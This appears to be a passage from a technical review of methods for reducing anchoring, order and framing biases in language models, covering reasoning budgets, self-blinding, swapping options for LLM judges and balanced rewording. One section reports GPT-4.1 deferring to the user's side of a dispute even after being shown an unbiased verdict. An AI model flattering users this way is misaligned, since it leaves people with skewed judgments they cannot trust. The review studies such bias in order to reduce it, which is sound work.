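Psychologists often attribute biases such as anchoring to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can override. If the same were true of language models, their biases should shrink as they reason for longer. Kraishan tested this prediction in October 2026 on the seven models and 30 business scenarios described earlier. Kraishan limited the reasoning models to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen3, always reason, so Kraishan compared them with related models that do not.

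The token limits were a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437 tokens on average at the lowest positive limit and only 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 at every positive limit, because the service converted all of those limits into the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of calls. Kraishan therefore related each model's bias to the number of tokens it actually used, a precaution that other tests of a "reasoning budget" should include.

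Reasoning did not reduce bias. In all four model families, the reasoning model had a slightly larger average bias than its comparator. The overall difference was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment does not show that reasoning increases bias, but any average benefit is probably tiny compared with typical scores of 0.24 to 0.30. No model's bias fell reliably as it used more tokens. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the signed score moved further from the human direction, which in most of these tests meant further from zero.

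The experiment used only five items per bias, so it could have missed a benefit confined to one bias, most likely framing. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models resisted the effect of wording in choices like the disease problem. Kraishan notes that Knipper and colleagues found something similar for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, but no comparable gain on other biases. The experiment also did not go beyond about 3,400 tokens per answer.

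Reasoning can remove the bias completely when the model can calculate the answer. Jhang tested four compact or open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6) on the paired questions about success and failure rates described earlier. When the models answered directly, their estimates differed by 9.2 percentage points between the two wordings. When the prompt told them to work through the arithmetic first, the difference was 0.00. Once a model has converted a 40% failure rate into a 60% success rate, it is working with the same figure under either wording. In many of Kraishan's scenarios, the model has to give a manager's estimate or preference, which it cannot calculate in this way.

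The reasoning also has to suit the problem. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Jhang gave models a three-line template for writing down a starting probability, a shift for the evidence and a final estimate. The template suits problems that involve updating a belief, and on those it reduced Nemotron's average error from 24.1 to 16.7 points. On the success-rate questions, which call for a weighted average, GPT-4o-mini overshot with the same template, and its error rose from 13.7 to 28.5 points.

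Asking a model to think step by step about a prompt that contains a persuasive but irrelevant sentence can raise or lower its accuracy. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, it raised average accuracy in eight of the 12 combinations of model and subject and lowered it in three. The worst result came from Llama 3.1 70B on biomedical questions with the threat of punishment, where accuracy fell from 66.4% to 3.0%. The model's written steps may have included the threat as a factor in choosing the answer. Sumita and colleagues also found mixed results, though less extreme ones. When GPT-3.5 had to give a reason with its choice, herding fell from 52.4% of pairs to 36.8%, but its preference for the first text rose slightly.

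### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by guessing again later and averaging the two, because the second guess has partly different errors. In a similar method for models, the user prompts the model to give several estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right. Software then takes the weighted average.

Averaging estimates helps much less when their errors are strongly correlated. If each of *m* estimates has error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the plain average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*). Averaging five estimates therefore cuts the variance by 80% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 8% if the correlation is 0.9.

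Estimates written in a single reply are unlikely to be independent, since each can draw on the earlier ones. One of Jhang's examples concerns a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz. Asked directly for the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Asked in a separate request for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

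In November 2026, Jhang reported a larger test of this format on the four compact or open models. Some questions required updating a probability from evidence, and others were the paired success-rate questions. The figures are averages in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Answer format | Error when updating a probability | Error on success-rate questions | Gap between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
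| One direct answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic first, then one answer | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Requesting weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points compared with requesting estimates alone, because the models wrote worse estimates when asked for weights. The weighting itself had little effect, since the results changed by less than 0.1 points when Jhang averaged the same estimates with equal weights.

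On the success-rate questions, the weighted format lowered the error by 5.8 points on average compared with one direct answer. But most of that came from Gemma, whose error fell by 31.5 points, and leaving out a single model could turn the average improvement into a small loss. On probability updates, the format raised the error by 5.5 points. Doing the arithmetic first worked best on every measure, and it needs only one final answer.

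The format had mixed effects on stronger models too. In one experiment, researchers told models that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, which should have been close to 100%. Asking for several weighted estimates reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points but increased gpt-oss-120b's by about 10 points, as mentioned earlier. On problems that required combining a base rate with a test result, Sonnet 5.5 was nearly perfect when it answered directly, and the longer format added about one point of error.

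Jhang also tried to fix the format by having the model commit to a single estimate before listing five in rising order. In an exploratory experiment with unusual answer scales, this cut GPT-4o-mini's gap between wordings from 13.1 to 6.8 points. A preregistered follow-up tested the two changes separately on the four other models and found no reliable average benefit from either.

### Ignoring information and not having it

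Warning a model about a bias means asking it to answer as if it had never seen the trigger. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether models can do this. They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, and varied the person's gender and race to make 520 prompts. They also wrote a blinded version of each decision that omitted both. The model's answer to the blinded version is the answer it would give without knowing the person's gender or race, so it serves as the target for that case.

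An answer's log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of "yes" when the choice is between "yes" and "no". An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Adding race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log-odds by an average of 3.85 from its answers without those details. Telling it to ignore the details increased the distance to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern, with distances of 1.34, 2.49 and 5.46.

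Some of these shifts would not change a decision. A move from 8 to 12, for example, takes the chance of "yes" from 99.97% to 99.999%. But others reversed the bias. On a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 at first favoured male applicants of every race, but when asked to answer as if it didn't know, it consistently favoured female ones, by a larger margin. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, so an audit of those averages alone would have recorded a partial success.

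To cancel a bias without removing its cause, a model would have to know how far the bias shifted its answer, and in which direction. The prompt doesn't supply this information, so the model has to guess and can easily overcorrect. People have a related difficulty in recalling what they expected before they learned an outcome, and usually overestimate how predictable it was. Jhang gave this task to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with an instruction to set the outcome aside. All three erred in the opposite direction, giving the outcome a lower probability than when they didn't know it. Leaving out the instruction raised Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 points, so the instruction accounted for at least part of the overcorrection. The wording of the question and the models' possible familiarity with the public test items may also have contributed.

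A rewritten prompt should go into a new conversation, because rewriting it in the same one does not solve the problem. In another condition, Christian and Mazor placed a clean version of the scenario below the original and asked the model to consider only the clean version. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but GPT-4.1's answers still differed from the blinded ones by 7.25 and leaned towards "yes" overall. The original remained in the context, so the model could still attend to it.

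Showing the model its own blinded answer was the remedy that worked. Christian and Mazor first gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. A third of GPT-4.1's calls under the "ignore" instruction still contained gendered pronouns. The researchers then wrote the blinded prompts themselves and gave each model its copy's answer, which both models mostly adopted. Their decisions came closer to the blinded ones than under any other remedy, and no significant bias for or against a group remained.

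Deference to the user was harder to remove. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, each with an account from both sides, and changed only which account the user claimed as "my side". That label moved GPT-4.1's log-odds by 9.34 towards the user. Telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 *against* the user. Showing it the verdict of a copy that was given the parties only as "Person D" and "Person Q" left a much smaller bias than the instructions did, but GPT-4.1 accepted that verdict more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). The researchers call this knowing sycophancy, since GPT-4.1 had been shown the unbiased answer. The difference shows at least that the label still had some effect.

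A developer who already knows what to hide can skip that last step by using the blinded answer directly and never showing the model the label, which takes one call instead of two. This is unsuitable when the hidden fact is relevant to the decision, and Christian and Mazor point out that fairness sometimes depends on knowing a fact about someone.

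## Reducing order effects by swapping positions

A developer can hide an applicant's name from a model, but a list of options has to appear in some order. Remedies for order effects therefore usually involve showing the model the options in several orders and comparing or combining its answers. This doesn't require knowing in advance which position the model favours.

### How often order changes the answer

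In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, Qwen2.5-7B on 31% and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. On easier school science questions, the rates ranged from 6% to 30%. Order seems to matter most when a model is unsure. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment on four commercial models in which Tamba could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

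An LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts, has the same weakness. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the two answers in 439 comparisons and counted how many verdicts changed, then subtracted the number that changed when they resent the original prompt. The difference was 37 and 21 per 100 for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jev, the decision model described earlier, and seven others like it were worse than those five. All eight had a position bias, of up to 24 per 100, although every prompt told them to ignore the order.

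So a developer with a new general-purpose model may have little order bias to fix, but should check for it on the actual task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, and 908 of its verdicts depended on the order. In 794 of these cases it chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders, and in one it chose whichever was shown first.

### The swap-flip rate

When a judge must pick a winner, the swap-flip rate is the share of pairs for which it picks the same *slot* in both orders, and therefore a different text each time. If the judge may also answer "equal", there are more outcomes to count. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, distinguish four. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders:

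| Outcome | Pairs | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The same text wins both times | 60 | The preference survives the swap, though it may still be wrong |
| The same slot wins both times | 20 | At least one of the two verdicts is wrong, but not which |
| "Equal" in one order only | 12 | The verdict changed with the order, and the pair yields no reliable winner |
| "Equal" both times | 8 | The judge consistently declines to choose, which does not prove the texts equally good |

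The swap-flip rate is 20%, and the total disagreement between orders is 32%. Both figures are necessary because a judge can replace reversals with ties in just one order without becoming more consistent. The share of pairs with a stable winner, here 60%, matters too, because a judge that always answered "equal" would have zero disagreement.

If 16 of the 20 reversals favour the second slot and 4 the first, the judge leans towards the second. If they split evenly, chance may explain them, since a judge that chose at random would reverse on half of all pairs, equally often in each direction. Sending the same pair twice in the same order shows how often verdicts change by chance. In Zarei and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini changed 11% to 13% of its decided verdicts between identical calls.

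The remedies differ a good deal in cost. For an item with *k* options (two, when a judge compares two texts), they need these numbers of calls:

| Remedy | Model calls per item |
|---|---|
| Swap a pair and accept only agreement | 2 |
| Swap a pair and allow "equal" | 2, or 4 if the judge first analyses each text |
| Average over rotations | *k* |
| Average over rotations balanced by reversals | *k* if *k* is even, 2*k* if it is odd |
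| Average over every order | *k*! |
| Subtract an order effect estimated on a sample | *k* for each sample item, then 1 |
| Calibrate against human judgments | 1 or more, plus the human labels |

### Accepting only agreement

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule for judges, which is to accept a verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise record a tie. In the example, this produces 60 winners and 40 ties, but the judge declared a tie in both orders in only 8 of those 40. The other 32 are unresolved, and a developer who needs a winner can send them to a stronger judge or a person.

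Verdicts that stay the same after swapping tend to be consistent with one another. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among sets of three summaries where every pair had the same winner in both orders, at most 1.7% contained a cycle, but as few as 117 of 800 sets met that condition. Agreement between orders also does not rule out other biases, since a judge that favours longer texts will favour them in either position.

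### Averaging over several orders

Averaging the results from both orders gives an answer for every item. If a judge gives text A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%. Each text has occupied each slot once, so the average doesn't depend on which order came first. Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging changed the decision models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

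The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of options, from 24 for four options to 720 for six. The standard shortcut is cyclic permutation, which uses only the rotations. For four options, these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option appears once in each position, so a constant bonus for coming first helps all of them equally. When a model returns only text, Hanna and Feng take a majority vote instead of an average.

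Averaging reliably makes answers more stable, but its effect on accuracy varies. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026), four small models answered two sets of questions about pictures. Averaging over rotations cut the share of answers that changed with the order from 5–13% to 1–2%, while accuracy rose by about one percentage point at most. In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) found a larger gain in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Averaging over six rotations of six options raised accuracy from 64.0% to 68.9% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 69.8% to 75.6% for Gemma-4-31B.

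Yuan and Yuan also found that rotating the options does not remove every order effect. Rotating ABC gives BCA and CAB. If the list is read as a circle, B follows A, C follows B and A follows C in all three. An effect that depends on this circular order is the same in every rotation, so averaging over rotations cannot cancel it, but including the reversed lists can. For an even number of options, a set called Williams orders includes the reverse of each order and needs no more orders than rotation does. One such set for four options is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, in which each option still appears in each position once.

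On the six-option questions, rotation left 13.5% of the order-related variation in Qwen's averaged predictions and 11.1% in Gemma's. Williams orders left 5.2% and 6.6%. They improved accuracy over rotation by only 0.7 points across seven models, and one of the tests of that gain missed the threshold that Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. Their proof implies that a test cannot detect the order effect that remains after averaging if it uses the same set of orders, so a developer who averages over rotations should check the result with reversed lists.

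Hanna and Feng tried to eliminate order effects by showing the model each option alone and asking for a score from 0 to 100, which also takes *k* calls. But the models often gave two options the same score, and an arbitrary tie-break decided whether the answer was right on 5% of MMLU questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21% for Llama. Options such as "all of the above" make no sense alone, and on questions containing one, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with the ordinary format.

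### Order effects in rubrics

Order effects can also occur when a judge grades a single text, because a rubric that defines each score from 1 to 5 is a list of options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models with ten orders of the scores, five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and five of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score appeared twice in each position, so an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding worked examples at both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

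Balancing the positions cancels position bias by design, but it does not necessarily bring the scores closer to people's. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders with ten readings of the usual order, on stories and summaries that people had also graded. Balancing detectably raised the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by at most 0.083, and never detectably lowered it. They conclude that balancing improves agreement with people mainly when the judge is strongly biased. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B fit this conclusion, since their correlations rose on both datasets, but it is only a rough guide. On the stories, Gemma-3-12B was more biased than Qwen3.5-27B, yet its correlation did not rise, while Qwen's rose by 0.076.

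Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones, and three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%, so most of the benefit came from varying the order rather than from asking more often.

Order can affect which response ranks first even where correlations barely change. When Xu and colleagues used the scores to rank four responses to each prompt, replacing scores from the usual order with the balanced average changed the top response on 15% to 41% of prompts. This happened even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had no overall lean. When a prompt asks for several grades at once, the order of the criteria also shifts the grades, by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

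### Allowing an "equal" verdict

A judge forced to choose between two equally good texts may choose by position, so letting it answer "equal" ought to help. Zarei and colleagues tested this on summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models wrote the summaries, which were trimmed or extended to about a tenth of the article's length so that length would not decide the outcome. Four judges compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after. The table gives the results as percentages. Its last two columns describe a longer procedure, in which the judge analyses each summary alone and then compares the two on four criteria, with "equal" allowed.

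| Judge and position of the article | Disagreement, forced choice | Disagreement, "equal" allowed | Disagreement, analysis and "equal" | Stable winner, analysis and "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 28.0 | 37.7 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 45.9 | 42.8 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 27.1 | 39.2 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, after | 48.6 | 57.2 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
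| GPT-OSS-120b, before | 25.2 | 38.6 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, after | 23.7 | 31.4 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, before | 53.2 | 69.8 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, after | 32.7 | 30.8 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

When the models had to pick one summary, swapping the order changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the setting. Adding an "equal" option to the same prompt increased total disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's outright reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but it called another 26.4% equal in one order only. DeepSeek used "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its reversals rose by about 17 points, so merely offering the option changed how it chose between the summaries.

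The analysis step worked much better when the judges could also answer "equal". Zarei and colleagues report that the two together cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. Their baseline is a forced choice on each criterion, which was less consistent than one overall choice in seven of the eight settings. Compared with the simple forced choice in the first column, the full procedure still improved consistency in seven settings but made GPT-4o-mini less consistent in one. It also produced far fewer winners, because the judges answered "equal" in both orders on more than half of the comparisons. Those answers are reasonable if the summaries really are equally good, but the study had no human ratings to check this.

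The direction of the bias depended on where the article appeared in the prompt. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. An order effect measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

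### Estimating the order effect and subtracting it

If a model's bias is consistent across questions, a developer can measure it on a sample and correct later answers without asking each question twice. *Bits or permutations?* describes a method for multiple-choice questions called PriDe, which permutes the options on a small sample to estimate how much probability the model gives each label regardless of content. It then divides each new prediction by that estimate. Suppose the model gives label A 40% on average and B, C and D 20% each. If it gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on a new question, dividing each figure by its average gives 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the corrected answer is B.

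PriDe needs access to the model's probabilities, and its benefit can be small. In Yuan and Yuan's tests, it changed accuracy from 64.0% to 63.6% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 69.8% to 70.8% for Gemma-4-31B. Averaging improved accuracy much more, but used six times as many calls. PriDe applies the same correction to every question, so it cannot adjust for an order effect that varies between questions.

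*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives each competing model a quality score *q* and each judge an order effect *b*. The log-odds that the judge prefers A to B are *q*(A) − *q*(B) + *b* when A comes first, and *q*(A) − *q*(B) − *b* when A comes second. Showing the judge the pair in both orders separates the order effect from the difference in quality, because *b* is half the difference between the two log-odds.

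Not every pair needs to be judged in both orders. If the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, adding the three log-odds cancels the quality scores and leaves 3*b*. This method does not work for a preference for long answers, because an answer has the same length in every comparison. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) covers biases of this kind and recommends statistical correction only under certain conditions.

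Subtracting the order effect gives a different probability from averaging the two orders. If the quality difference is 1 in A's favor and the order effect is 2, the judge prefers A with probability 95% when A is first and 27% when it is second, an average of 61%. Subtracting the order effect gives 73%. Both methods pick A, but averaging understates its lead, which can distort a ranking built from many comparisons. Subtracting assumes that the order effect, *b*, is constant for each judge, so a developer should estimate it again after changing the prompt's layout.

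### Calibrating against human judgments

Removing the order effect recovers the judge's own preferences, which may differ from people's. DIAL therefore adds a stage that uses a limited number of human comparisons. In its simplest form, this stage assumes that human scores follow the judges' shared ranking and estimates only how strongly they follow it. Ranking 20 models from human data alone would require estimating 19 numbers. With *n* human comparisons, the expected excess error is about 19/(2*n*) using human data alone and 1/(2*n*) using this form of DIAL, plus a penalty if people disagree with the judges. More human data do not reduce that penalty, so an adaptive version uses human comparisons to revise the shared ranking.

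Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on more than 410,000 judgments by 21 LLM judges, from three collections that also contain human preferences. They kept nearly all pairs in a single order, then added eight artificial judges that looked only at position. Methods that ignored order deteriorated, while DIAL stayed stable. In Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots, a ranking model fitted only to human votes needed 800 votes to give usable estimates in every trial. With fewer human votes, DIAL agreed well with the votes held back for testing. DIAL ranks models but does not correct the verdict on each pair.

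CaLLM, the method in *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), corrects individual verdicts and calls the judge only once per pair of answers. The judge outputs its confidence that the first answer is better, and a second program, trained on human choices, adjusts that figure. If the judge gives 80% for a group of pairs in which people chose the first answer 65% of the time, the program lowers the figure towards 65%. It makes such corrections for many overlapping groups at once, a technique called multicalibration, and finds the groups itself from numerical representations of the two texts.

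With Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, CaLLM reduced the error linked to position by a median of 64% across five datasets, compared with at most 36% for the other methods, including averaging both orders. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. The comparison is uneven because averaging needs no human labels, while CaLLM trained on about 570 to 59,000 human choices, four-fifths of each dataset. CaLLM did best on the large datasets. On RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs, averaging both orders left less position error than CaLLM did until the researchers explicitly specified how position defined the groups.

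Unlike the swap-flip rate, CaLLM's position error compares the judge's confidence with human choices across a group of pairs, so it can be low even if individual verdicts change when the answers are swapped. Anyone who needs each verdict to be independent of order still has to swap at least a sample of the pairs.

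## Reducing framing effects by restating the question

Giving the model both wordings of a question at once can reduce framing effects, because the answer then no longer depends on which wording the writer chose. This is the counterpart to reordering a list, which does nothing about framing because it leaves the wording unchanged. Giving both wordings works best when they are exact complements, such as lives saved and lives lost, and is harder when a change of wording also changes what the model can infer.

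### Measuring the gap between wordings

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, define framing disparity as the bias under positive wording minus the bias under negative wording:

FD = *B*₊ − *B*₋

*B* can be any bias measure. In one of their tests, eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters made yes-or-no decisions about people. The decisions came from the same collection that Christian and Mazor used, and each had a positive and a negative version. For example, "Should the bank approve this loan?" might become "Should the bank refuse this loan?", where "no" is the favourable answer. The bias score is the average difference in the log-odds of a favourable decision between one group and a reference group. The table compares non-binary people with men.

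| Model | Positive wording | Negative wording | Average | Framing disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.244 | 0.299 | 0.272 | −0.055 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.215 | −0.247 | −0.016 | 0.462 |

Gemma's odds of a favourable decision were about 24% higher for non-binary people than for men under positive wording, and 22% lower under negative wording. Llama's decisions favoured non-binary people by a similar amount under both wordings. An audit that looked only at the average would therefore find Gemma almost unbiased and Llama much more biased.

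Switching to positive wording everywhere would not solve the problem. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, bias was on average twice as large under negative wording. The pattern reversed on prompts that invite a harmful answer about a group. Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 8.8% of the positively worded prompts and 3.5% of the negatively worded ones. This is probably because friendly phrasing makes harmful stereotypes harder to recognise.

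A score that compares groups also misses any shift that affects them all equally. If negative wording raised a model's loan refusal rate by the same amount for every group, the framing disparity in the table would not change. The tester should therefore apply the same subtraction to the decisions themselves. For GPT-4.1's choices in the disease problem and its variants, that gives 100% − 38%, or 62 percentage points.

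### Stating both sides

Suppose a prompt reads "5% of these loans defaulted. Should the bank sell the portfolio?" The writer can balance it in four steps:

1. Identify the outcome and the total it refers to (defaults, out of all the loans).
2. Work out the complement, which is 95%.
3. State both figures in the same units and drop loaded words such as "only": "95% repaid and 5% defaulted."
4. Name both choices in the question: "Should the bank keep the portfolio or sell it?"

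Restating the question turns a prompt that says "95% repaid" and one that says "5% not repaid" into the same text. Because the model then receives identical input, any remaining difference between its answers is sampling noise.

The second step needs care. If some of the loans are still running, the 95% that have *not defaulted* have not all been repaid. The balanced sentence must also put one figure first, so a tester should try both orders.

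CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) compares this kind of rewrite with two other remedies. Its researchers sent each of nine OpenAI models 900 prompts covering ten investment scenarios, and changed only whether the wording was positive or negative. The framing effect was strongest and most consistent for client retention and for drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its peak. Both have simple complements. For example, a fund that lost 8% of its clients kept 92%.

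Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Using a separate model to look for biased prompts and restructure them helped in most tests. Having a person rewrite the prompts to include both perspectives helped most. This ranking fits the earlier results on warnings.

The CFA Institute calls the manual rewrite "human-in-the-loop" and concludes that human oversight is the most effective safeguard. But the person contributed a balanced prompt, which a fixed template can write at no extra cost when the figures come from a database. The result doesn't show that someone reading the model's *answers* would notice the bias. The comparison with the detector may also be uneven, because the detector first had to classify each prompt as needing a rewrite or not, and detectors can raise false alarms. A ranking doesn't show how much bias remained after the best remedy, and all nine models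 came from one company, so an investment firm would still have to run the paired test on its own prompts.

When the two sides don't fit naturally into one prompt, the developer can ask the question both ways and combine the answers. Researchers at Columbia Business School recommend this. They varied the framing of a question, its labels and the order of the items across 5,447 prompts to GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Asking twice doubles the number of calls, but it also measures the gap between the two framings. Averaging suits estimates better than choices. GPT-4.1's rates of choosing the certain option, 100% and 38%, average to 69%, but there is no reason to think it would choose that option 69% of the time if it saw both sides.

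### Generating the opposite wording

The alternative wording of a verbal comparison can't be calculated. For example, Lim and colleagues note that the stereotype that men are more rational than women can also be expressed as women being more emotional than men. Their method, DeFrame, has the model write the alternative itself. The model first answers the question, then decides whether the question's wording is positive or negative and rewrites it with the opposite wording. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently, then revises its first answer using that guideline.

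DeFrame takes four model calls per question, while the earlier prompting methods that Lim and colleagues tested take one to three. Those methods included instructions to treat groups equally, requests for reasoning, and a second pass to revise the answer. On BBQ, all of them narrowed the gap between wordings, but DeFrame did best, cutting framing disparity by 92% and the bias score by 93% on average across the eight models. On the prompts inviting harmful answers, the earlier methods reduced the number of harmful answers but often left the gap in place. On the yes-or-no decisions, their results were unstable, and they sometimes widened the gap.

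Lim and colleagues also added DeFrame's steps one at a time. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two parts of BBQ, on a scale where zero means no bias and 100 is the maximum.

| Procedure | Disability, average bias | Disability, framing disparity | Gender, average bias | Gender, framing disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.0 | −12.3 | 4.8 | −3.9 |
| Revision only | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −5.1 |
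| Guideline and revision | 0.5 | 3.4 | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Opposite wording, guideline and revision | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −2.5 |

The second row shows that a remedy can appear to succeed while widening the gap between wordings. Before revision, the model's gender bias score was 2.8 under positive wording and 6.7 under negative wording. Revision lowered these scores to about −2.3 and 2.8. The average is now close to zero, but only because the model answers against the stereotype under positive wording and with it under negative wording.

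Adding the opposite wording, the step specific to DeFrame, removed nearly all of the remaining gap for disability but made little difference for gender. On questions about race, it changed the disparity from 0.80 to −0.78, reversing the sign but barely reducing the size. Much of the improvement in this model therefore came from revising the answer, even without the opposite wording. Lim and colleagues repeated the test on three other models and report that only the full procedure narrowed the gap consistently.

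The BBQ figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the test used only questions whose correct answer is "Unknown", so caution improves the score under either wording. The yes-or-no decisions are a better check because "Unknown" is not an option, and DeFrame reduced both bias and disparity there too.

A model can also change a question's meaning by rewriting it. "Men are more rational" and "women are more emotional" express related stereotypes, but someone could believe one and reject the other. A developer who uses DeFrame should read a sample of the opposite versions to check that they mean the same thing. For a prompt that contains only a percentage, a balanced sentence reduces the framing effect in one call.

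### When the wording carries information

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which tested models including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, argues that framing effects depend on how people interpret a scenario in context as well as on its mathematical outcomes. On this view, models may have learned these habits of interpretation from human language. If so, some of what is counted as bias in a paired test may be a sensible reading of the prompt.

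Suppose credit officers mention the default rate, rather than the repayment rate, in 80% of their reports on weak portfolios and 40% of their reports on sound ones. Seeing the default rate then doubles the odds that the portfolio is weak. A model that became more cautious would be using real evidence, which the balanced rewrite would remove. If the wording came from a template, it would not provide this evidence.

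The best response is usually to replace the hint with the fact behind it. If the officer wrote "5% defaulted" because similar loans default at a rate of 2%, the prompt should include that rate. A tester can also borrow Jhang's method for separating random cues from informed ones, by telling the model in one version of the prompt that software picked the wording at random and in another that an experienced officer chose it.

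Some test prompts that look equivalent also differ in the facts they state. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote by all of humanity. The first says that anyone who chooses A will survive, while anyone who chooses B will die if fewer than half choose B. The second says that if more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than half choose B, everyone will survive. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. The share choosing B rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's.

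Wang and Zhang treat the two versions as logically equivalent, and the outcomes do match, except that the second version doesn't cover an exact tie. But the first version states that A is safe and doesn't mention that everyone could survive by choosing B. The second states that everyone will survive if B wins, but readers have to infer that A is always safe. Neither mentions that everyone also survives if everyone chooses A. The wording is also relevant to the choice because B is safe only if enough others choose it, so a voter who assumes that everyone has read the second version has some reason to expect more votes for B.

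The large shift therefore reflects missing information as well as wording. A balanced prompt would state what happens to people who choose A and to people who choose B if A wins, if B wins, and if there is a tie. If the models' answers still depended on the emphasis with this prompt, the case for calling the shift a bias would be much stronger.

### Existing policies and new ones

The same difficulty arises when a prompt describes a policy as already in force. In a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot recommends against the pause, but when the staffer asks whether to repeal an existing pause, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

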